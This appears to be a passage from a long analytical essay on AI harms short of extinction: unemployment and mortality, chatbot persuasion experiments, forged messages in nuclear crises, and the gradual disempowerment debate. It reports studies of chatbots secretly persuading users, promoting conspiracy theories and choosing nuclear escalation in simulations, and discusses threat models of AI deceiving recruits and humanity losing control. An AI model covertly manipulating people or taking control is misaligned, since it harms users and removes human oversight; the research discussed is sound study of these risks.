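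The study covers men with long careers at one firm, in a state with a severe recession, so it probably overstates the effect on a typical worker. European results vary. Swedish men died at higher rates for up to four years after their workplaces closed, while a Finnish study found no increase. Europeans often have health insurance that doesn't depend on a job, and tend to lose less income. This may explain some of the difference, but not all of it, because Dutch records also show a sizeable rise in deaths after job loss.

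### Why death rates fell in the Great Depression

American death rates fell in the 1930s, when they should have risen sharply if losing a job is so dangerous. Unemployment reached 23%, according to Scientific American's *When the Economy Is in the Red*, yet life expectancy rose from 57.1 years in 1929 to 63.3 in 1932 (Landers, 2009).

In *Life and death during the Great Depression*, Tapia Granados and Diez Roux compared yearly death rates with economic growth from 1920 to 1940. For most age groups, deaths peaked in boom years such as 1923, 1929 and 1936–37 and fell in the slumps of 1921, 1930–33 and 1938. Suicide was the exception, but it accounted for less than 2% of deaths.

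The researchers suggest this is because people work longer hours in booms, which brings more stress, drinking and smoking. Fewer people also die on the roads when the economy is weak. The Depression may have contributed less to the rise in life expectancy than the raw numbers suggest, because life expectancy was already rising before 1929 and the gain for the population as a whole was not unusual compared with that trend.

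Sullivan and von Wachter see no conflict with their own results. In a recession most people keep their jobs and may work a little less, without losing much of their lifetime income. A displaced worker loses the income. Here is an invented example in which 20% of workers lose their jobs and become 50% more likely to die, while the other 80% become 15% less likely to die:

0.20 × 1.50 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.98

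The national death rate falls by 2%, even though losing a job raises a person's risk of death. If 80% lost their jobs and 20% kept them, the same calculation would give a 37% rise. The Depression therefore offers little reassurance about a future in which most people permanently lose their work.

It also may not apply to poorer countries. *Business cycle and mortality in Spain* reviews research that found Spanish death rates fell faster in the crisis years 2008–11 than in the four years before, among nearly all wealth groups. But *The public health impact of economic fluctuations in a Latin American country* reports that in Colombia between 2000 and 2010, deaths among people aged 20 to 44 fell when a region's economy grew.

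### An illustration with 100 million displaced workers

The table estimates how many people might die if AI displaced 100 million workers at once. It assumes that 3 in 1,000 of them, or 300,000 people, would have died each year anyway. This rate is a round number for people of working age, and doubling it would double every result. The table then applies the increases in mortality measured in Pennsylvania, including the 20-year average from an earlier version of Sullivan and von Wachter's *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes*.

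| Rise in the death rate | Extra deaths per year | Years to reach a million, if the rise lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 50–100% (first year) | 150,000–300,000 | 3 to 7 |
| 15–20% (average over 20 years) | 45,000–60,000 | 17 to 22 |
| 10–15% (after 20 years) | 30,000–45,000 | 22 to 33 |

In Pennsylvania the first-year effect on mortality didn't last, so a single wave of layoffs would probably take well over a decade to cause a million extra deaths. It could take only several years if more waves followed, or if laid-off workers never found other work or received any help.

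A million deaths would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study, whose experts gave inequality and unemployment more than a 10% chance of reaching that level. Even then, 99% of the displaced workers would survive. Even if all of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers lost their jobs and their death rate doubled, about 11 million more people would die each year, or 0.13% of humanity.

However, the illustration leaves out the most dangerous possibility, a society in which food supply, emergency services and government also fail. Displaced steelworkers in Pennsylvania still had all three, so we can infer little about that case from the measured increases.

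### Unrest, war and hunger

Unrest is the most likely consequence of mass unemployment, but protests and riots alone rarely kill more than a tiny share of a population. Argentina is a useful test because its economy has collapsed repeatedly. In December 2001, protests left about 39 people dead and forced the president to resign, and unemployment passed 20% the following year, but the state survived. Macchia, Mariani and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of death trends in Argentina, 1990-2017*, examined every death record from those 28 years and found that the death rate, adjusted for age and sex, fell over the period, with two interruptions.

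A state could break down more completely if it ran out of money. Income tax and social insurance contributions supply about half of government revenue in rich countries, and most of that comes from wages. If AI eliminated half of all wages, governments would lose much of their revenue just as far more people needed support. If they failed to replace it by taxing the companies that own the AI, hospitals and police forces might stop working, and people would then die of treatable diseases and local violence. As with infrastructure failure, the deaths would be concentrated among those who depend on the services, and other countries' governments would keep working unless they lost their revenue too.

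War could kill many more. In 1932 about 30% of German workers were unemployed, and the Nazis became the largest party in parliament. The war they started killed perhaps 70 million people, or 3% of humanity. But the United States had mass unemployment at the same time and elected Franklin Roosevelt. Unemployment seems to have made disaster in Germany more likely but not inevitable, since the disaster also required a lost war, weak institutions and the Nazi movement. Mass unemployment today would contribute to extinction risk mainly by raising the chance of nuclear or biological war, so it belongs among the risk factors.

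Hunger follows most directly from lost incomes, because people who can't afford food can starve even when there is plenty. The 1943 Bengal famine killed between two and three million people. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the harvest had not been exceptionally bad, and that farm labourers starved because the price of rice rose far beyond their wages. Some historians dispute his harvest figures, but few doubt that poor people can go hungry when food is available. If AI left hundreds of millions of people without an income, they might be unable to buy food even if robots grew as much as ever.

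Even so, the Bengal famine killed about one in twenty people in the province. And lost wages alone wouldn't starve people who grow their own food unless they also lost their land, as happens in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

### Who would own the output

There is a strong economic argument that the worst effects of mass unemployment need not happen. AI can replace most workers only if it can do their work, so food, medicine and houses would still be produced, probably in greater quantities. If growth rose to the 4% a year that economists forecast under rapid AI progress and stayed there until 2050, the American economy would be about 2.6 times its present size, compared with 1.8 times at their best guess of 2.5%. A society that rich could give everyone who had lost a job a comfortable income.

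Berger raises a related objection to predictions that combine explosive growth with mass unemployment. The people who make them seldom explain what all the new production would be for, since companies can't sell it to customers who have no money.

But the owners of the machines might not need those customers. They could trade with one another, or use the extra capacity to build more data centres, weapons or rockets. Saloky expects AI to benefit owners of capital at workers' expense. Whether displaced workers share in the gains depends on taxes, property law and who controls the government. Some writers argue that workers who lose their jobs would also lose their political leverage.

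Even governments that are willing to share the proceeds of AI disagree about how to do it. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, would rather use the money to create jobs in care, education and public services than pay people who are out of work. He argues that workers have more bargaining power when employers compete for them. Cash payments would be quicker to arrange and would reach people who can't work, but they leave recipients dependent on whoever controls the payments.

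Either policy requires a government that can tax the gains. The American government could tax an American AI company. If the same company's software replaced 1.68 million Filipino contact centre workers, most of the profits would arise outside the Philippines, and the Philippine government might have little to tax. The world could be far richer while some countries had no way to feed people who had lost their jobs, unless richer countries chose to pay.

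## Experiments on persuasion and false information

False information ranked first among the concerns in AI Impacts' survey, and it is the easiest of the three everyday harms to study directly. Researchers can't cause widespread blackouts or mass job loss as an experiment, but they can pay thousands of people to argue with a chatbot and measure whether their views change.

"AI misinformation" can mean three different things, though. One is accidental error, in which a chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody wanted. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that AI assistants had given to questions about the news, and found a significant problem in 45% of them. (Models have improved since.)

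People have also used AI in deliberate influence campaigns. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fake news stories for small and medium-sized outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

The last harm is the loss of any shared way to tell what is true. This can happen even if no one believes a lie, if people stop believing accurate reports. More accurate AI would reduce accidental errors, but it wouldn't stop a disinformation campaign or restore trust. Most of the experiments are about deliberate persuasion.

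### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports some of the largest experiments. In these, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

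A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by about 6 points compared with a control group, while a conversation with the same model moved it by about 9. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. The researchers also changed the models and their instructions to see what increased persuasion.

| Change to the AI | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different final training | 3.5 |
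| Choosing the replies that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models only) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person it is talking to | 0.4 |

The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Tailoring messages to each person, which many warnings about AI propaganda emphasise, made the least difference.

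Those claims also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. However, when they told one model to make facts up, it said more false things without becoming more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, suggests in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot asked for a huge number of facts eventually runs out of good ones.

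Rand and other colleagues also published experiments on elections in *Nature* the same week. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) reports that 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot supporting either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. The chatbots moved the other candidate's supporters by roughly two to four points out of 100, and by about ten points in similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. The American effect was weaker but still present a month later. It was seldom large enough to change how someone planned to vote. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

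### AI against debaters and canvassers

The models in those experiments are now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared some newer models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and the most successful persuaders could win up to £1,000.

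| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human typing speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 14 |

The AI seems to have won because it could write so much so quickly. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

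Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If one voter in ten had such a conversation, the average opinion across the electorate would differ months later by

0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19 points

which could matter in a very close vote but is nowhere near mass conversion.

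AI can also influence what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the AI's effects on behaviour had no detectable relationship with its effects on attitudes, so we can't infer what people would do from an experiment that measures only their opinions.

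### Talking people into and out of conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued either for it or against it. GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version argued either side almost as readily and about as effectively.

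The results on remedies were more encouraging. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but remained good at debunking them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. When an AI corrected the false claims after the conversation, participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. However, everyone who had been misled received the correction immediately, which is not how corrections work outside an experiment.

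Debunking seems to work mainly through facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers shortened the AI's replies, disclosed its aim and presented the exchange as a debate, but only removing factual evidence and arguments made the debunking much less effective.

Emergencies pose a problem for debunking because few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested debunking within days of the July 2024 attempt to kill Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with AI still lowered belief in the conspiracy theories participants held by about 7 points out of 100, compared with a chat about something else. In the Trump case, where almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI relied more on urging people to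 wait for evidence.

### Persuasion in everyday use

All of these experiments put people in a conversation with an AI that was trying to influence them, but in ordinary life someone has to start that conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks between June and September 2026. For some users, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of it. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

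The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month 21 percentage points towards the chatbot's side. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it 1 point, which could be due to chance. A more sensitive three-question measure detected an effect from the hidden persuasion, but it was about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

Part of the reason was that the chatbot rarely had an opening to mention basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw a mention, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Even among users who saw one, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark in a chat about household budgets is much less persuasive than a quarter of an hour of argument.

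Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few people have firm opinions, so hidden persuasion about abortion or immigration would probably have even less effect. But they told the chatbot to be discreet. A company or government that didn't mind getting caught could push much harder, though users rated even the discreet version as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

### Were the fears overblown?

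In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that people already had access to far more false material than they wanted to read, so producing more would change little. They added that crude fakes already satisfied people who wanted to believe them, and that a personalised message still had to reach its target.

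The 2024 elections went much as Simon and Altay expected. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they concluded that the large effects others had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. The *Science* experiments support their views on personalisation, and the hidden-persuasion trial supports their views on reach.

They were less right about quality, because their argument dealt mostly with things people read or watch. A chatbot can answer objections, and in the *Science* experiments conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. Demand has changed too, because people now go to AI for information. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. But elections came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations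 with Claude in late September 2026.

Campaigns use AI more than they used to. By October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth over $137 million in the midterm campaign, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Nobody has yet shown how many votes this spending changed. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, wrote after the midterms that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remain open.

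The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, treats manipulation as a form of malicious use. It says that AI can match people at changing beliefs in experiments, but that its use for manipulation in the real world is not yet widespread. The comparison with expert debaters has since made the first claim out of date, but the second still looks reasonable.

Simon still thinks AI is unlikely to swing elections soon, but in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* he now worries more that it could steadily erode trust in institutions. There is less evidence about this than about persuasion. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, in which politicians could win back support by falsely dismissing a true scandal as misinformation. This worked against written reports but not against video,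 though that may change now that convincing fake video is cheap to make. AI is not much help in detecting fakes either, since most of the chatbots that Ahmed and his colleagues tested in 2026 couldn't recognise AI-generated images, sound or video, including content they had generated themselves.

### A forged message in a nuclear crisis

Nuclear war is the fastest way a falsehood could kill millions of people. In November 1979 someone mistakenly fed a training exercise into the American missile-warning system, and screens showed a huge Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and stood down within minutes.

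Nuclear launch orders travel through their own channels and need secret codes, so a fake video of a president announcing a strike would not work as one. Deceiving a leader about an enemy's intentions would be easier. During the Mumbai terrorist attacks in November 2008, a hoax caller pretending to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The caller did not use AI, which can now imitate a minister's voice. When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, a fake video showed a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some news outlets repeated it. Neither incident led to a nuclear launch.

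The biggest difference from the debunking experiments is time. Researchers ran those experiments days after the event, while a leader who believes missiles are on the way may have less than ten minutes to decide. If officers used the same AI to interpret both satellite and radar data, the radar check might also repeat a mistake made in the satellite check.

AI might also give leaders bad advice. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them. The crises were recognizably simulations, with no real lives at stake, and no government is known to have given an AI authority to launch. The results are therefore weak evidence about a real crisis, but they are a good reason not to give AI that authority.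 In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement doesn't cover AI that only interprets warnings or suggests responses.

A falsehood could plausibly contribute to a nuclear war, especially between countries already close to one. The link from nuclear war to human extinction is much weaker. RAND's researchers expected humanity to survive even if every warhead were launched, however the war began.

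### A failed response to an epidemic

False beliefs have already made epidemics worse. The health research organisation KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 American deaths from COVID-19 (roughly 0.07% of the population) between June 2021 and March 2022. False claims about vaccines caused at most that many deaths over those months, because some people went unvaccinated for other reasons.

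People may doubt that an outbreak is real even when the disease kills most of those it infects. The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed about two thirds of the people known to have caught it. Yet when Vinck and colleagues (2019) surveyed 961 adults in two affected cities for *Institutional trust and misinformation in the response to the 2018–19 Ebola outbreak*, a quarter said the outbreak wasn't real. These people were also less willing to accept a vaccine.

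Health workers still ended that outbreak, after about 2,300 deaths. But Ebola spreads through close contact, and an airborne germ would leave much less time to persuade people. AI could promote false cures across a country, or it could patiently answer millions of people's doubts. The conspiracy experiments suggest it would be good at either.

To kill everyone, though, an epidemic would have to reach the islands and remote settlements that RAND expected would isolate themselves. A false all-clear might persuade some of them to reopen their harbours too early. But an attacker would have to fool them all, including places with little or no internet access, and would still need a germ capable of killing everyone there.

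### Recruiting people for an attack

According to RAND, to exterminate humanity an AI would need, among other things, to persuade or deceive people into helping it. Persuading someone to sign a petition is very different from persuading them to join a plot to commit mass murder. Costello, Rabb and colleagues found that talking to an AI did not change people's support for political violence, but the AI in their study was trying to calm people down, and support was already very low.

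Average effects are the wrong measure here because an attacker needs only a few recruits. Suppose one person in a million (an invented figure) would help with a massacre after enough encouragement from an AI. An AI that talked to 500 million people would reach about 500 such people. An experiment with 77,000 participants, as large as the one in *Science*, would have less than an 8% chance of including even one.

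On Christmas Day 2021, a young man entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend had encouraged him.

Willing recruits aren't enough, however. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, trained scientists and plenty of money, but its biological attacks failed and its nerve gas killed just over a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. It mainly lacked technical skill. An AI able to supply that skill would make recruits much more dangerous, but the weapon, rather than the persuasion, would then cause the deaths.

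Deception may be more useful to an attacker than persuasion. A laboratory technician or lorry driver can help with an attack without changing their views, as long as the work looks legitimate and they are paid. None of the persuasion experiments measures how easily an AI could recruit people this way.

### Could false information kill everyone by itself?

False information could cause extinction without a war, a germ or some other killer only if it made people end their own lives or stop having children. Something like this happened on a small scale in November 1978, when more than 900 people died at Jonestown, a religious settlement in Guyana, most of them from poison their leader had told them to take. But the settlement was isolated in the jungle, armed guards surrounded the group, and about a third of the dead were children who had no choice.

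To cause extinction through persuasion, an AI would have to succeed everywhere, in every language, even among people who distrust it or have never used it. Anyone who resisted would survive. If it persuaded people to stop having children, the families who ignored it would raise the next generation. The AI would therefore need something close to mind control over every human group, but the best persuader in the experiments moved opinion by about 14 points, and most of that effect disappeared within a year.

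This is why most accounts of extinction treat false information as a risk factor, but it can still add a good deal of risk. In the invented table near the start, the engineered pandemic had a 100-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If false information made people distrust official warnings, and this raised the pandemic's chance of becoming global from 50% to 75%, the chance of extinction would rise to 150 in a million. The disease would cause all the deaths, but false information would account for the extra 50 in a million.

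The Delphi panel's estimate of a 12.8% chance of a catastrophe from false information by 2030 is compatible with a contribution that small, because its definition of catastrophe included civil wars and a public unable to tell what is true. Someone could expect either of these without expecting human extinction.

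## The argument that slow harms can add up to permanent loss of control

A long blackout, mass layoffs or widespread false information would leave most people alive, so these harms add little to an extinction estimate as direct causes. Some researchers argue that it is a mistake to judge them one at a time, because people could permanently lose control of their future through a series of changes that are each survivable.

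Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the best-known version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They use the term for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government that could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. They also published a conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). CBS News brought the idea to a general audience in October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

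### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One is that people deliberately control them, such as by voting, striking or boycotting companies. The other, which the researchers think is easy to overlook, is that all three have always needed human work and thought.

In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore produce mostly what people with wages want to buy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even a dictator reasons to educate people and avoid enraging them. Because ideas have always spread from person to person, a belief that destroyed the communities that held it tended to disappear with them.

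AI could remove that need. If it did nearly all work more cheaply than people, most wages would disappear, and companies would sell to whoever still had money, including other automated companies. The government would collect its taxes from AI firms. Automated police wouldn't refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and AI systems could keep spreading an ideology even if it badly harmed its human followers.

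Competition makes it hard for companies and governments to limit their use of AI. A company whose managers approve every decision loses customers to a faster one that lets AI decide, and a government that keeps humans in command worries about rivals that don't. Young people stop training for work they expect AI to take over, so employers have fewer people to hire and more reason to automate. Each of these choices can be sensible for whoever makes it.

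People could try to use one system to repair another, for example by having the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then come to depend on the state for money while the state stopped depending on them. AI companies could also use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

The process could end in two ways. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of a much larger economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get basic necessities because automated companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

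### Which premises rest on evidence

| Premise | Kind of claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Empirical | History of taxation, schooling and oil states, which supports it only in part |
| AI will remove most of that need | Prediction | AI can do more and more kinds of work, but total employment has barely changed |
| Competition rewards those who replace people | Empirical for routine tasks, a prediction for important decisions | Long history of automation |
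| Failures in one system weaken the others | Empirical in single cases, a prediction for society as a whole | Corporate lobbying, state propaganda |
| The loss becomes permanent | Prediction | No precedent |

Countries funded by oil money instead of taxes on work are the closest thing to a test of the first premise. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites them to argue that governments that don't need workers lose their reason to look after them. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty", which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens get free schooling and health care and pay no income tax on their wages, but they don't elect a national parliament. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy long before it found any and has remained one.

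Oil money seems to make it easier for rulers to deny people a say, though not always, and those rulers don't necessarily let people go hungry. This pattern fits relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. The comparison with AI is limited because even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials.

The forum post *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions may serve people less well today than Kulveit and colleagues assume, in which case the rest of their argument needs re-examining. If governments already ignore most people, the danger could be smaller, because those people have less to lose to AI, or larger, because they have less power to defend what they still have.

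Current labour data can't settle whether AI will remove the need for human work. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. A healthy job market in 2026 is therefore compatible with both their theory and their critics' views.

The hardest premise to support is that the loss of control would be permanent. Cruel regimes of the past depended on people, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit would disappear in a society that could run without people. No such society has existed, so history can't show whether they are right.

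### Slow damage followed by a sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh describes a different way for small harms to add up in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She calls a risk decisive if it comes from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing the world's resources, and accumulative if smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

The argument depends on resilience, the ability to keep functioning after a shock. A power grid with 20% spare capacity can lose a plant that supplies 10% of its electricity. If years of neglect have cut the spare capacity to 5%, losing the same plant causes a blackout. Similarly, a society that had lost much of its trust, employment and security might collapse after a shock it would once have survived.

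Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, forged material has made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Because people no longer trust one another or their governments, they can't organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

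She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19 as an example of how quickly a local crisis can become global. That is a good argument about how harm spreads, but the world recovered from the pandemic. Interconnection alone doesn't explain why the survivors of a collapse could never rebuild, and there is no other reason in her scenario.

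In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the distinction to argue that people who work on AI safety consider too few ways a catastrophe could happen. That criticism is fair even if Kasirzadeh's scenario is incomplete, because someone who looks only for a single disastrous event would miss a slow loss of resilience.

### Lost influence or collapse

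The two theories begin similarly but have nearly opposite endings. In gradual disempowerment, the automated economy works so well that it no longer needs people, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario it breaks down. Under the formula from Sienicki and Sienicki given earlier, the collapse is a catastrophe that humanity fails to recover from, while gradual disempowerment belongs in the separate term for existential outcomes without a catastrophe.

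A collapse might reverse gradual disempowerment. If data centres and automated factories lost electricity for years, farms, workshops and armies would need human workers again, and those workers would regain some bargaining power. A society too damaged to run its machines can't also be permanently governed by them. But fear of a collapse could lead to disempowerment, because people may give AI more control to prevent one.

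The invented example below shows how unemployment, distrust and automated infrastructure could interact. It borrows the loss of 40% of jobs from Kasirzadeh's scenario.

| Step | What happens | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI replaces 40% of workers, including most engineers who can run the power grid by hand | A tax on AI companies pays for benefits and keeps repair crews in practice |
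| 2 | Tax revenue falls, and the government cuts benefits and emergency services | Voters elect a government that shares out the gains from AI |
| 3 | Many people stop believing official statements, and forged videos make real ones easy to dismiss | Local doctors and community leaders keep people's trust |
| 4 | A faulty update disables the AI that runs most power grids | Crews restart the grids by hand |
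| 5 | Too few crews remain, and many people ignore rationing and attack supply lorries | Retired engineers return to work, and countries that still have power send help |
| 6 | The government gives another company's AI emergency control of power, food and policing, and order returns | People take those powers back after the crisis |

Unemployment makes the blackout longer because the people who could have restarted the grid have left the industry. Distrust makes it deadlier because rationing works only if most people cooperate. If the crews were still employed or people trusted the government, the same faulty update might have caused only a few days of disruption.

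For a permanent collapse, recovery would have to fail at step 5. Electricity would have to stay off almost everywhere, with the survivors and their descendants unable to rebuild. For permanent disempowerment, recovery would have to fail at step 6, after electricity is back and the shops are full again. Giving AI emergency powers wouldn't be enough by itself because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people may keep the right to make decisions, other systems they could switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. All of these would have to stop working permanently.

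How likely that is depends on whether the chance of recovery shrinks over time. Suppose people have a 5% chance each year of taking the powers back. The chance that they still haven't done so after 50 years is

0.95⁵⁰ = 0.08

or 8%, and it keeps falling towards zero. Now suppose the yearly chance halves every ten years, as the people who remember how to run the grid die and automated policing improves. Then there is about a 36% chance that they never succeed. The main objections to gradual disempowerment are, in effect, reasons to expect something closer to the first case.

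### Whether people would notice and resist

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) argues that both theories treat people as onlookers. Jedlička says they include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the social mechanisms that could change the outcome. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI.

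Jedlička also doubts that every country would go the same way. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval large enough to change how people develop it, or to make them stop developing it. He calls this a "social singularity".

He is right that a smooth worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely, and differences between countries are a serious problem for the claim that it would be global. But he overstates how much the two theories leave out. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt, and argue that automated surveillance and policing could prevent it. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating damage allows for partial recoveries.

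Jedlička's examples also don't refute the central premise. The Luddites failed to stop the machines. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI because studios still needed people to write their programmes, but a strike by people no employer needs would put little pressure on anyone. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early. Jedlička himself warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves just because they often have, and he accepts that humanity could lose control permanently.

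Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a way that loss of control could become permanent. Institutions treat human judgement as slow and expensive, so they use less of it. People then lose the skill and standing to challenge what AI decides, so institutions delegate more, until nobody can reverse the process. There is some evidence for the loss of skill. For example, Polish doctors who had got used to working with AI found fewer growths when they worked without it. But there is no evidence that the process would become irreversible, and a hospital that noticed the problem could retrain its doctors.

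The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people may recognise an AI takeover or a coup too late to act, whereas gradual disempowerment would give them time to study the problem as it developed. He adds that if everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" is relative to a sudden takeover and could still mean only a few years. People may also fail to solve a problem they have noticed. Governments signed a treaty on climate change in 1992, but global emissions kept rising for decades.

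### Whether loyal AI could protect people

Davidson also thinks AI could defend human interests if it did what people wanted. Workers might lose their wages, but people would still own the companies, and AI could invest on their behalf as well as it could for anyone else. Governments could tax any income AI systems earned and give the revenue to people. Truthful AI advisers could warn leaders if they were about to lose control.

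He accepts that only a small share of people own much capital, so a few owners and officials are more likely to end up with nearly all the power. That would be a disaster for everyone else, but humans would still be in charge. He guesses that *all* humans losing power, even though AI does what its developers intend, is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He presents these as rough notes after a couple of days' thought, so readers can infer little from the guess beyond the direction of his doubts.

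David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes that ownership protects people so well. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads.

The aristocrats are a good example of relative disempowerment, though few of them went hungry. The kings are a worse example, because what happened to them looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of power. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688 after an invasion.

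A stronger reply to Davidson is that AI may serve institutions instead of people. A company's AI could maximise profits and a ministry's AI could follow its regulations, both exactly as instructed, while people outside lost influence over both institutions. Davidson doubts that presidents and chief executives would let this happen to themselves, because they could ask their own AI for advice and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement.

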